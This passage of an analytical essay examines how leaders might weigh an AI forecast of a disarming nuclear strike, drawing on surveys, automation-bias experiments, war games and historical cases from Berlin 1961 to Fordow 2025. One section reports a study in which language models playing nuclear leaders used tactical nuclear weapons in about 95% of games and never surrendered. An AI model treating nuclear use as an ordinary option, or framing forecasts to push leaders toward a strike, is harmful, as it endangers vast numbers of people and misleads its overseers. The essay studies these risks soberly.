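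In one version, a conventional strike had a 90% chance of destroying North Korea's ability to retaliate. If it failed, the retaliation could kill up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans on the Korean peninsula, and another 300,000 people in three American cities. When the researchers lowered the stated chance of success to 50%, the share of people who preferred to strike fell from 41% to 23%.

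If people believed the story, these answers roughly show how confident they needed to be before striking. About 23% would strike at even odds. Another 18% needed odds between 50 and 90%, and the other 59% either needed more than 90% or would not have struck at any odds. The 23% accepted even odds although, on the story's highest figures, lowering the odds from 90% to 50% raised expected American deaths from about 31,000 to about 157,000.

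Some of them may have thought that waiting was more dangerous. One supporter compared a 10% chance of retaliation after a strike with a 100% chance of a future attack without one. For someone who believes this and sees no other drawback to striking, the required confidence falls to zero. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* attributes this view to the wording of the story, which ended with a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that military action would probably be less effective later. The story did not mention diplomacy or explain why North Korea would start a war likely to destroy its government. According to 38 North, this suggested a false choice between attacking now and suffering an attack later.

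The wording probably did raise support, but most people in the survey did not think war was inevitable. When asked, 63% said the threat of devastating retaliation could deter Kim Jong Un from using nuclear weapons. The criticism also applies to how a real AI forecast might be presented. A briefing that gave the odds of success, warned that the opportunity to strike was closing and left out the alternatives could push a president towards striking even if every number in it was correct.

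Putting American cities at risk had surprisingly little effect on support for the strike. Support was slightly higher when retaliation could reach the three cities than when it could reach only South Korea, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haworth and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the threat to the cities as a sign that North Korea was more dangerous, and so as a reason to act. If so, the threat would have raised both D, the loss if the strike fails, and w, the danger of waiting.

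Another group received no estimate of success, and a third of them assumed that a conventional strike had at least a 75% chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had said there was no conceivable way for an air strike to do this, because nobody could know where all the weapons were. A president would hear from people like Hecker, but the result suggests that a leader who receives no estimate would not necessarily expect failure.

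### When 90% feels like certainty

Haworth and colleagues suggest that some supporters of the strike may have treated a 90% chance of success as if it were 100%. They attribute this to the pseudocertainty effect, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their evidence is that some supporters used phrases such as "to stop them from a launch on us". But these people may have been describing the purpose of the strike rather than its odds. None of the strikes in the survey had a 100% chance of success, so the researchers could not check whether people responded to 90% as they would to certainty.

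Tversky and Kahneman used the term for a more specific mistake. In one of their problems, people had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game. They had to choose in advance whether to take $30 for certain at that stage or an 80% chance of $45. About three quarters chose the $30. Other people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles once both stages are counted, but most of this group chose the chance of $45. The certain $30 had seemed attractive in the first problem even though people had only a 25% chance of reaching the stage where they could collect it.

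An AI planner could create the same impression without reporting anything false. Suppose it predicts that the strike is certain to succeed if its list of launchers is complete, and that there is a 90% chance the list is complete. If the strike would fail with an incomplete list, its overall chance of success is 90%. A leader who focuses on the prediction of certain success will overestimate that chance. Reporting only the overall figure would avoid this but hide the assumption that most needs checking. The safest briefing would give the overall figure first, then the forecast that assumes a complete list.

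### What the public would accept

Public opinion matters here mainly because it affects I, the harm to the attacker from acting even if the strike works. The North Korea survey suggests that fear of public anger may restrain American leaders less now than it did in the late 1940s. When the story described a nuclear strike expected to kill 15,000 North Koreans, 33% of respondents preferred it, but 50% said they would approve if the president ordered it. Support did not change significantly when the expected deaths rose to 1.1 million.

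The gap between preference and approval suggests that a president could expect more support after giving the order than polls had shown beforehand. That support might not last, since Haworth and colleagues note that support for a president often drops steeply as American deaths mount. Much of the support also depended on who was president. At even odds, 44% of Donald Trump's supporters preferred the conventional strike, compared with 8% of everyone else.

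The survey cannot show how confident a president would need to be to order a strike. The respondents answered an online questionnaire and bore no responsibility for the result. They also could not question the estimate, which came from a news story and involved no AI system. The survey asked about an attack on North Korea, whose arsenal is tiny compared with Russia's or China's. A failed strike on either Russia or China could kill far more than 300,000 Americans.

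### Numbers or words

Planners could avoid giving the president a percentage and say only that success was "very likely". American intelligence agencies have often preferred such phrases, explaining in one estimate on Iraq that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The fear is that a number makes a guess look scientific, so leaders act on it too readily.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 national security officials from two advanced military courses and 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel or just below. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or program of aid to local forces, with the probabilities given either in words or as percentages. They then rated their support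 for the proposal on a seven-point scale.

The table shows how much average support changed when numbers replaced words. In the hostage rescue, for example, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location was 80% in the optimistic version, 65% in the neutral version and 50% in the pessimistic version.

| Version of the proposal | 208 officials | 1,458 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −0.10 | −0.39 |
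| Neutral | −0.39 | −0.75 |
| Optimistic | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| All | −0.10 | −0.45 |

If numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. The overall change was statistically significant online but not among the 208 officials. The researchers gave another 199 officials only the neutral hostage rescue scenario, and the effect there was clear. Average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting to gather more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

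This is reassuring about middling odds, but an AI system that recommended a disarming strike would probably report a much higher figure. The effect almost disappeared in the optimistic versions. One possible reason is that "very likely" can mean anything from 80% upwards under American intelligence guidelines. Readers may take the phrase to mean 90% and be disappointed by a stated 80%. A figure of 99% would be higher than most people imagined, so it might increase support instead. Friedman and colleagues did not test odds that high, or a proposal whose failure could bring nuclear retaliation.

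Leaving out the probability of success can also hide whether even the best plan is too likely to fail. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", but he did not say how likely success was. American military doctrine likewise tells planners to find the option with the best chance of success, without necessarily estimating that chance. An AI system could correctly identify the best of a thousand plans for a disarming strike even if all of them were too likely to fail.

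In the second experiment, participants judged the probability that each of 35 statements about world affairs was true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Using numbers instead of words made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate participants. A leader faces a similar task after hearing the AI's forecast, because someone has to estimate r, the chance that the picture behind the forecast is sound.

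Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found widespread overconfidence. Suppose an adviser is 95% sure that the AI's picture is sound, but advisers who feel this sure are right only 75% of the time. As in the earlier example, the AI states a 99% chance of success if its picture is sound, and the chance is 20% if the picture is wrong. The adviser would then put the overall chance of success at about 95%, when it is really about 79%. A leader who required at least 89.1% would strike by mistake, even though the AI's 99% was correct.

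Training may partly correct the problem. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' performance. A government could train the president's advisers before a crisis, though the improvement might not last through it.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by attacking a decoy that the system has labeled as a launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, an official might stop looking for launchers because the AI has reported no more of them, a mistake that could be fatal in a disarming strike.

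Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. For a leader who thinks waiting is safe, this is less dangerous than trusting a machine too much, because rejecting a sound forecast means giving up the gain V, while accepting a false one risks the much larger loss D. But aversion can also make a leader more likely to strike, for example if the AI system reported a 60% chance of success and trusted generals promised victory.

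Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser's description mentioned either "extensive testing and training" or testing and training that were still under way.

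People changed their answers 23% of the time. They followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were fully trained, but the AI more often when both were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to mistakes than an inexperienced analyst.

Knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect. Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people had heard about AI, how well they answered questions about it, and whether they had programmed or used it. They estimated how often people with different backgrounds in AI would change an answer after the algorithm advised them.

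| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew least about AI were wary of it, people with a little background relied on it most, and those with the most background were more selective. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A head of government who used a chatbot every day but had no technical training might be among those who rely on AI most. But the differences are only a few percentage points and come from comparing different people, so they do not prove that teaching one person about AI would change that person's reliance on it in the same way.

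Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, since the advice might be right. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI used its advice better, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The description of the adviser is more relevant to a president. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right than one described as still in training. Even so, people followed the algorithm about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that it had been extensively tested. This small effect came mostly from people who already trusted AI. If leaders behave the same way, a good test record might mainly persuade those who already trust AI.

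People who did well in the practice rounds were less likely to accept the algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice answer right changed their answers 18% of the time after seeing it, compared with more than 25% of those who got none right. But everyone in the experiment answered before receiving advice. A president would have no independent count of China's launchers to compare with the AI's, so personal confidence might offer less protection against bad advice.

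### Cadets, officers and good records

Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians because they have to act quickly and may not know how the software works, or less prone because they train for decisions with serious consequences. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey.

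The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The academy's teaching on AI and on making decisions under pressure may explain the difference, but the study could not show that training caused it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited finished the survey. Those who volunteered may have been unusually interested in the subject, though they also earned a small amount of course credit. All were years away from advising a president or serving as one.

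Kahn and colleagues also describe surveys of military samples by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which participants trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of when its use was appropriate and how closely people should supervise it. This is encouraging, but an officer who favors close supervision in a survey may find it harder to provide when the system has tracked thousands of objects and the officer must decide within an hour.

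People may supervise a system less well when it has a good record. In a review of earlier experiments, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People have less reason to check a system's next answer after seeing many correct ones. A long record of confirmed predictions would help a leader trust a strike planner, but it could also make officials less alert to the planner's first serious mistake.

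One response would be to add known errors to the system's reports during exercises and see whether officials notice them. This would keep officials in the habit of checking and measure how well they do it. It would not help with mistakes they had no way to find, such as missing a launcher hidden from every sensor.

### Distrust around a table

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that was closer to a meeting of a president's advisers than the aircraft task, which lasted a few seconds. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, had policy specialists and AI researchers play national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, they considered AI systems that combined intelligence, supported decisions and helped to choose targets.

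Players trusted human sources more than machines and discounted the AI systems' output. They worried that the algorithms might be inaccurate or that an enemy might have corrupted the data. Some said that decision-makers learn how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but not how much to trust an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human sources too.

The two groups of players distrusted the systems for different reasons. The AI researchers questioned whether the systems were technically realistic. The policy specialists could not judge this and tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. Wehsener and colleagues thought the results would probably have been very different without the technical experts, who knew which questions to ask. The results may therefore apply better to governments that include such experts in their deliberations.

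Real advisers might still accept a machine's forecast of a successful strike, despite the distrust that Wehsener and colleagues found in their exercise. The researchers did not measure the gap between trust in humans and trust in machines, and they held the exercise before AI systems could rival the best human forecasters. They also suggest that familiarity may eventually overcome the distrust. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to officials, a moderate amount of familiarity could lead them to trust machines too much.

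Some players who distrusted the systems still wanted to leave them on during the crisis to see how accurate they were, even though the players weren't comfortable acting on the results. In a real crisis, worried officials would still see the output, and they might find it hard to ignore a system that had just made several correct predictions.

One technical expert distinguished between using an algorithm to suggest ideas that people then verify and treating its answer as the verification. Most of the technical players thought the first use easier to defend. In planning a disarming strike, people could verify the reported location of a launcher, but not a prediction that the entire strike will work. Officials who began by using the system as a source of ideas could end up relying on it as proof that the strike will work.

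### Holding a key to the rival's network

A larger series of war games had less reassuring results. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) studied 580 players who played, in groups, the leaders of a fictional country facing a nuclear-armed rival. Some groups had a cyber exploit, a secret way to attack the rival's NC3. Some learned that their own NC3 might have a similar weakness. The researchers compared the groups to see whether certainty or doubt about the technology led to escalation.

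Fear about their own networks did not push players into an immediate nuclear attack. It did encourage some to give commanders launch authority in advance or to automate part of the response, which could lead to an accidental launch. The researchers worried more about the groups that held an exploit, because overconfidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces.

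This is evidence against Nikita Lalwani's expectation that a president would hesitate because nobody could test the capability. The players could not test their exploit on the rival's real network either, yet doubt about it did not reliably hold them back. They may have overestimated how dependable their secret advantage was, much as the survey's respondents may have treated 90% as certainty.

A more innocent explanation is that a player may have thought little would be lost if the exploit failed, since it was only software. D would then be small, and even a modest chance of success would be enough. But that player would have misjudged the rival's reaction, since under a nuclear policy like Russia's a failed cyberattack could be almost as dangerous as a failed missile strike. A president asked to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons would be much less likely to overlook the danger.

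However, leaders might face a disarming strike as a series of decisions. Advisers could first propose planting the malware, then moving submarines closer, and finally launching. Each early step might seem minor and reversible. By the last step the rival might have noticed, which would make waiting more dangerous. The games suggest that leaders could be less careful at the beginning than at the end.

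### Officials who held back

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of war games that American officials and military officers played during the Cold War. These players were much closer to real decision-makers than survey respondents are. They were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the opponent had them too.

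The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none and could not retaliate in kind, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain why they held back. They must have seen other drawbacks to using the weapons. These drawbacks belong in I and would remain even if a disarming strike were certain to succeed.

The officials in Pauly's war games seem more restrained than the public in the North Korea survey, but the two groups are hard to compare. The officials discussed a crisis with colleagues, who might have judged them for recklessness, while survey respondents answered alone. The games also took place when no adviser could plausibly promise to find every enemy weapon. An official who refused to use nuclear weapons then might decide differently if a trusted system produced a plan to remove the threat for good.

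Another weakness of war games is that presidents and prime ministers seldom take part, and the people who do know that nobody will die. This may make some players bolder, while others may be more cautious to impress their superiors. The games are better for finding out which arguments come up and which doubts players forget than for estimating how often a real leader would strike.

### What an AI adviser might recommend

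A leader may also ask the AI system what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for use on or near a battlefield. The models never chose to surrender, even when losing.

These results suggest that an AI adviser might treat nuclear use as an ordinary option, whereas Pauly's officials saw it as a threshold they did not want to cross. The results are not evidence about how human leaders behave. The models were given only the information in the scenario, and may have played it as a game to win. Newer, more capable models could behave differently, and so could a system built to advise a government, which would have different training and instructions.

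An AI system's tendency to escalate would matter most if the same system both estimated the odds and recommended the strike. An official who heard the recommendation first might interpret all uncertain intelligence as supporting it. A government could ask the system only for probabilities and leave the recommendation to people. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise mostly accepted an algorithm meant to reduce casualties, but were far more divided over one that analyzed the risk of escalation. Forecasting whether a disarming strike would work requires that same kind of analysis, because it involves predicting how the rival will respond.

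## Past decisions: what leaders asked when told a strike would work

At least five times, an American president has had to decide how far to trust a forecast about an attack that nobody had carried out before. Declassified records show some of what these presidents heard and asked. Unlike players in a war game, they were making decisions with real lives at stake, though none had an AI adviser or ordered a disarming strike.

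### Berlin, 1961: "a fair probability"

In June 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to settle the future of Berlin. President Kennedy had one plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62, which could send more than 2,200 aircraft and missiles against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, reported that the full attack would kill 54% of the Soviet population. It was also so large that the Soviet Union would probably detect it in time to retaliate.

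Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed studying a much smaller surprise attack. He counted 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases the bombers would use on their way to the United States, and 16 points at missile sites. A second wave could hit the staging bases, and some aircraft could hit two targets, so 41 bombers might be enough for the first wave. Kaysen added 14 more to allow for losses on the way. The bombers would fly in low from many directions and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He thought between half a million and a million Soviet citizens might die.

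Kaysen wrote that the United States had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but he gave no percentage for the plan as a whole. He called his allowance for losses "quite arbitrary" and assumed that Soviet air defences would shoot down no American aircraft. He believed there were at most eight Soviet missile sites, but the Air Force could target only four of them at the time. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air might escape however well the American crews flew. He said that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether his assumptions were valid.

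He also estimated what would happen if the strike only partly succeeded. The Soviet force could deliver between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, and a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people. By his figures, a single Soviet intercontinental missile carried seven megatons, so a strike that destroyed more than 99% of Soviet explosive power could still have left enough to devastate New York.

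The military's standards were far below what a disarming strike required. President Eisenhower had asked for a 75% assurance of severe damage to the other side's nuclear forces. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that planners wanted up to 97% assurance against the first 200 aiming points. If each of Kaysen's 88 points independently had a 97% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be about 7%.

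Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, gave him a summary of the study. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Taylor then sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, a list of questions that reflected the president's concerns. He asked whether an attack could spare cities or leave out China, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what would happen after a false alarm.

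On 20 September Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers. Power did not believe the latest intelligence estimate, which said the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He also advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, once American intelligence had located the main targets. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked his advisers how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles. He learned a week later that a crew on routine standby needed up to three hours, but a crew on alert with a fueled missile needed only five to ten minutes. An alert crew could therefore have fired after the first bomb in Kaysen's plan landed and before the last one did.

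No strike followed. The Joint Chiefs' chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan, and in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Burr notes that the brief record of the September meeting contains no discussion of the first-strike plan, so nobody can say whether Kennedy doubted the odds or had never seriously considered attacking. Kaysen said that he and his colleague had never encouraged anyone to put the plan in place, according to a summary of Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*.

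The study's most persuasive argument held even if the odds of success were poor. Kaysen wrote that the choice might be between "go" and SIOP-62, rather than between "go" and "no-go". If the alternative is a full nuclear war, almost any smaller attack looks better. In the threshold formula, the danger of waiting is then close to 100%, so the required confidence falls close to zero.

The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy on plans for a first strike. The magazine interpreted it as showing that some Air Force and CIA leaders thought the American lead in missiles might be large enough in late 1963 for a first strike to succeed. That forecast gave Kennedy a reason to wait in 1961, and no president acted on it in 1963.

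### Cuba, 1962: ninety per cent of what?

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb them or blockade the island, and he asked several times how many missiles an air strike would destroy.

On 20 October Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told his colleagues he planned to tell the president there was "every reasonable chance of hitting all those missiles" (Office of the Historian, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*). That afternoon Kennedy asked him how many missiles the Air Force could destroy on the coming Monday. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Taylor replied that the chiefs would rather attack on Tuesday. He later argued that this was the last chance to act before the Soviets camouflaged the missiles.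 The figure came from Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, who said the strike would at best destroy two-thirds of the missiles and the Soviets could fire the rest.

The next morning Kennedy met General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would carry out the attack. Time's *Oct. 27, 1962*, a participant's recollection, says Kennedy asked Sweeney whether he was certain he could take out all the missiles. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful", but said that even in the best conditions it was unlikely to destroy every known missile. Taylor added, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

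According to an estimate in the same notes, Cuba held about 48 missiles, of which American intelligence had located about 30. Destroying 90% of the located missiles would have left three of them and about 18 others, about 21 in all. Between 8 and 12 missiles were already operational.

CIA director John McCone, who was also there for part of the meeting, recorded it differently. McCone (1962) wrote in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* that McNamara and Taylor could not give absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles but "indicated a 90 per cent probability". That afternoon Taylor asked the other chiefs about the chances of getting the known targets, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force answered "90 percent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

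The 90% in these statements could mean three very different things. If Taylor meant the share of the 30 known missiles that would be destroyed, about three would survive. If McCone understood him correctly, there was a 90% chance that none would. If LeMay meant the chance of hitting each target, and the misses were independent, the chance of destroying all 30 was about 4%. Senior officials recorded the same number within hours of one another, but someone who read only McCone's memorandum would have thought the strike far more likely to succeed than Sweeney did. A president who received a figure of 90% from an AI system would depend on officials like these to explain what it measured.

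Kennedy's advisers also asked about the intelligence. On 19 October Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, asked whether the CIA had found everything, and McCone said it had not, according to his *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*. The next day Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wondered whether the Soviet bombers parked in the open were decoys. McCone thought the Soviets would not have sent a hundred shiploads of equipment as a trick. He also admitted the CIA did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba.

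Some of the intelligence was badly wrong. McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000. Russian accounts that emerged decades later put it at about 40,000 and revealed that nuclear warheads had arrived, including some for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. These mistakes mattered because Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all expected the strike to lead to an invasion.

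Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine, but he also ordered the armed forces to be ready to carry out the air strike at any time that week, starting Monday. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

A more confident forecast might not have changed the decision. According to Teaching American History, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that the attack would resemble Pearl Harbor and that the Soviet response could lead to general nuclear war. Even a promise to destroy every missile in Cuba would have met neither objection, because the attack would still have resembled Pearl Harbor and the Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons. The case is therefore an imperfect guide to a disarming strike, whose supporters would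 claim that it removed all means of retaliation.

The advisers also had different priorities. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch, in which the hawks favored whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favored whatever was least likely to cause a nuclear war, even if it was less effective. If leaders asked an AI system for the plan most likely to destroy the missiles, its answer could be accurate and still leave out what the doves wanted to know, which was how likely the plan was to cause a nuclear war.

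### Two gambles: the Bay of Pigs and Abbottabad

Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy had accepted much worse odds in Cuba. The CIA planned to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs reviewed the plan and concluded in February 1961 that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Office of the Historian).

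The report contained many warnings but gave readers no clear idea of the overall odds. The reviewers knew the quality of the exile force only from second- and third-hand reports. The troops had no training in landing from the sea, and their supplies would run short against even moderate, determined resistance. The air attacks should succeed if the CIA was right about Castro's air defences, but could fail if it was wrong. Ultimate success depended on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements.

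*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how people interpreted "fair chance" differently. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, later said he had meant it as a warning and that the chiefs put the odds at about three in ten. McNamara recalled reading it as a warning. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it. Castro's forces defeated the invasion within three days, and Kennedy wondered why nobody had told him it might fail.

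The CIA had sounded more optimistic. A chronology by the A-Mark Foundation records a January 1961 briefing that called the chance of holding the landing area long enough "very high". It also quotes a paper in which Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, gave the force "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war. The force could have held the landing area that long, and perhaps caused such a war, without bringing down Castro's government.

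A percentage would have removed some of the confusion, but it might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara later said he had known the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but had still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get. That may have been rational. If acting has no other downside and waiting is safe, a leader can accept a 30% chance of success as long as failure is less than about 43% as bad as success is good. Castro could kill or capture the exiles and embarrass Kennedy, but he could not destroy Miami. Five months later Kaysen used the same word, "fair", for a plan whose failure could have killed millions of Americans.

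In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Analysts had watched the site for months and linked it to al-Qaeda, but they could not identify the tall man who never left it. President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that the man was bin Laden, and they answered with numbers.

According to Friedman, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the odds that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put them at about 60%. Most other estimates were around 70 or 80%, but teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama reportedly complained that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". He treated the odds as 50-50 and ordered the raid.

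Jeffrey Friedman, who wrote that account, thinks Obama gave too much weight to the least credible estimates. In an interview with WUSF (2014), he said analysts should have presented a weighted average of their views and stated clearly how confident they were. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure. For example, a simple average of 95, 75, 60 and 35% is about 66%.

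Using 66% instead of 50% would not have changed Obama's decision in 2011, since he was willing to act at even odds. The estimates varied widely, but most were above the probability he needed. A leader considering a disarming strike might need 99%. If one AI system then reported 97% and another 99.5%, their estimates would be much closer together than those in 2011, but the difference could determine whether the leader attacked.

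Obama's advisers were estimating whether bin Laden was in the compound, not whether the raid would work. The commandos could practise the raid, and reportedly did so on a full-size copy of the compound. The copy had chain-link fencing where the real compound had solid walls. In Abbottabad the walls trapped the air beneath one of the helicopters, and it lost lift and came down. The commandos had missed this difference in rehearsal, but the plan had enough slack for them to carry on, kill bin Laden and leave in other aircraft.

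### Fordow, 2025: fifteen years of study

Iran built its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, probably 80 metres or more below the surface. On 22 June 2025 American B-2 bombers dropped 12 bombs on it. Each weighed about 13.6 tonnes, and the United States had never used this type of bomb in combat.

Four days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the preparation at a Pentagon briefing. An officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies how to defeat such targets, began to examine the site in 2009. He and a colleague worked on it for more than 15 years. They studied the geology, the construction materials, the ventilation shafts and the equipment going in and out, and watched what the Iranians dug from the mountain. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, so they worked with industry to develop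 one.

Caine said the developers carried out hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-size bombs on realistic targets. He said so many scientists were running simulations early in the program that it was secretly the country's largest user of supercomputer time. The planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which the Iranians covered with concrete shortly before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was to break the cover, the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier one failed.

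The spare protected the plan against a faulty bomb or aircraft, but not against a wrong map of the tunnels, because every bomb at a shaft depended on the planners being right about where it led. They had tested the weapon thoroughly and simulated its effects, but they could not test the map without attacking Fordow.

President Trump seems to have worried about this kind of uncertainty. Before the attack, The Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had told defence officials a strike made sense only if the bomb was guaranteed to destroy Fordow. Officials reportedly assured him that it would effectively eliminate the plant, but he did not seem fully convinced. No public record shows what changed his mind or whether anyone gave him a probability.

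American officials disagreed about the result almost at once. Trump announced that the strike had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked two days later, suggested that the strike had delayed the nuclear program by only months, though the agency had low confidence in that judgement. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could enrich uranium again within months.

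Part of the dispute was about what counted as success. Caine reported that the bombs had gone where the planners intended, but left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies because the military does not grade its "own homework". Bombs could hit both shafts and wreck the plant without destroying the program, since Iran might have centrifuges elsewhere. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and in November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to it.

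Fordow was a much easier target than a nuclear arsenal. It could not move, the Americans had studied it for 15 years, and Israel had already weakened Iran's air defences. Even so, American agencies could not agree on the effect of the attack. The United States could tolerate that uncertainty because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but it gave warning and killed nobody. A submarine that survived a disarming strike could retaliate with nuclear missiles within the hour.

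### The cost of being wrong

| Case | Stated odds | Evidence | Cost of failure | Alternatives | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | "Fair probability" of substantial success | Partial intelligence and untested assumptions | Millions of American deaths | Talks, conventional forces, SIOP-62 | No strike |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | "Fair chance", meant as about 30% | Second- and third-hand reports | Loss of the exile force, embarrassment | Cancel or revise the plan | Invasion, which failed |
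| Cuba, 1962 | At best two-thirds of all missiles, or 90% of known ones | Good photographs, but many missiles not located | Possible nuclear war | Blockade and talks, with a strike held ready | Blockade |
| Abbottabad, 2011 | 30 to 95% that bin Laden was there | Months of surveillance, no identification | Dead commandos, a crisis with Pakistan | Bombing, or more surveillance | Raid, which succeeded |
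| Fordow, 2025 | No public figure, but officials were confident | 15 years of study, full-size tests, simulation | Conventional retaliation, a surviving program | More talks, or leaving it to Israel | Strike, with disputed results |

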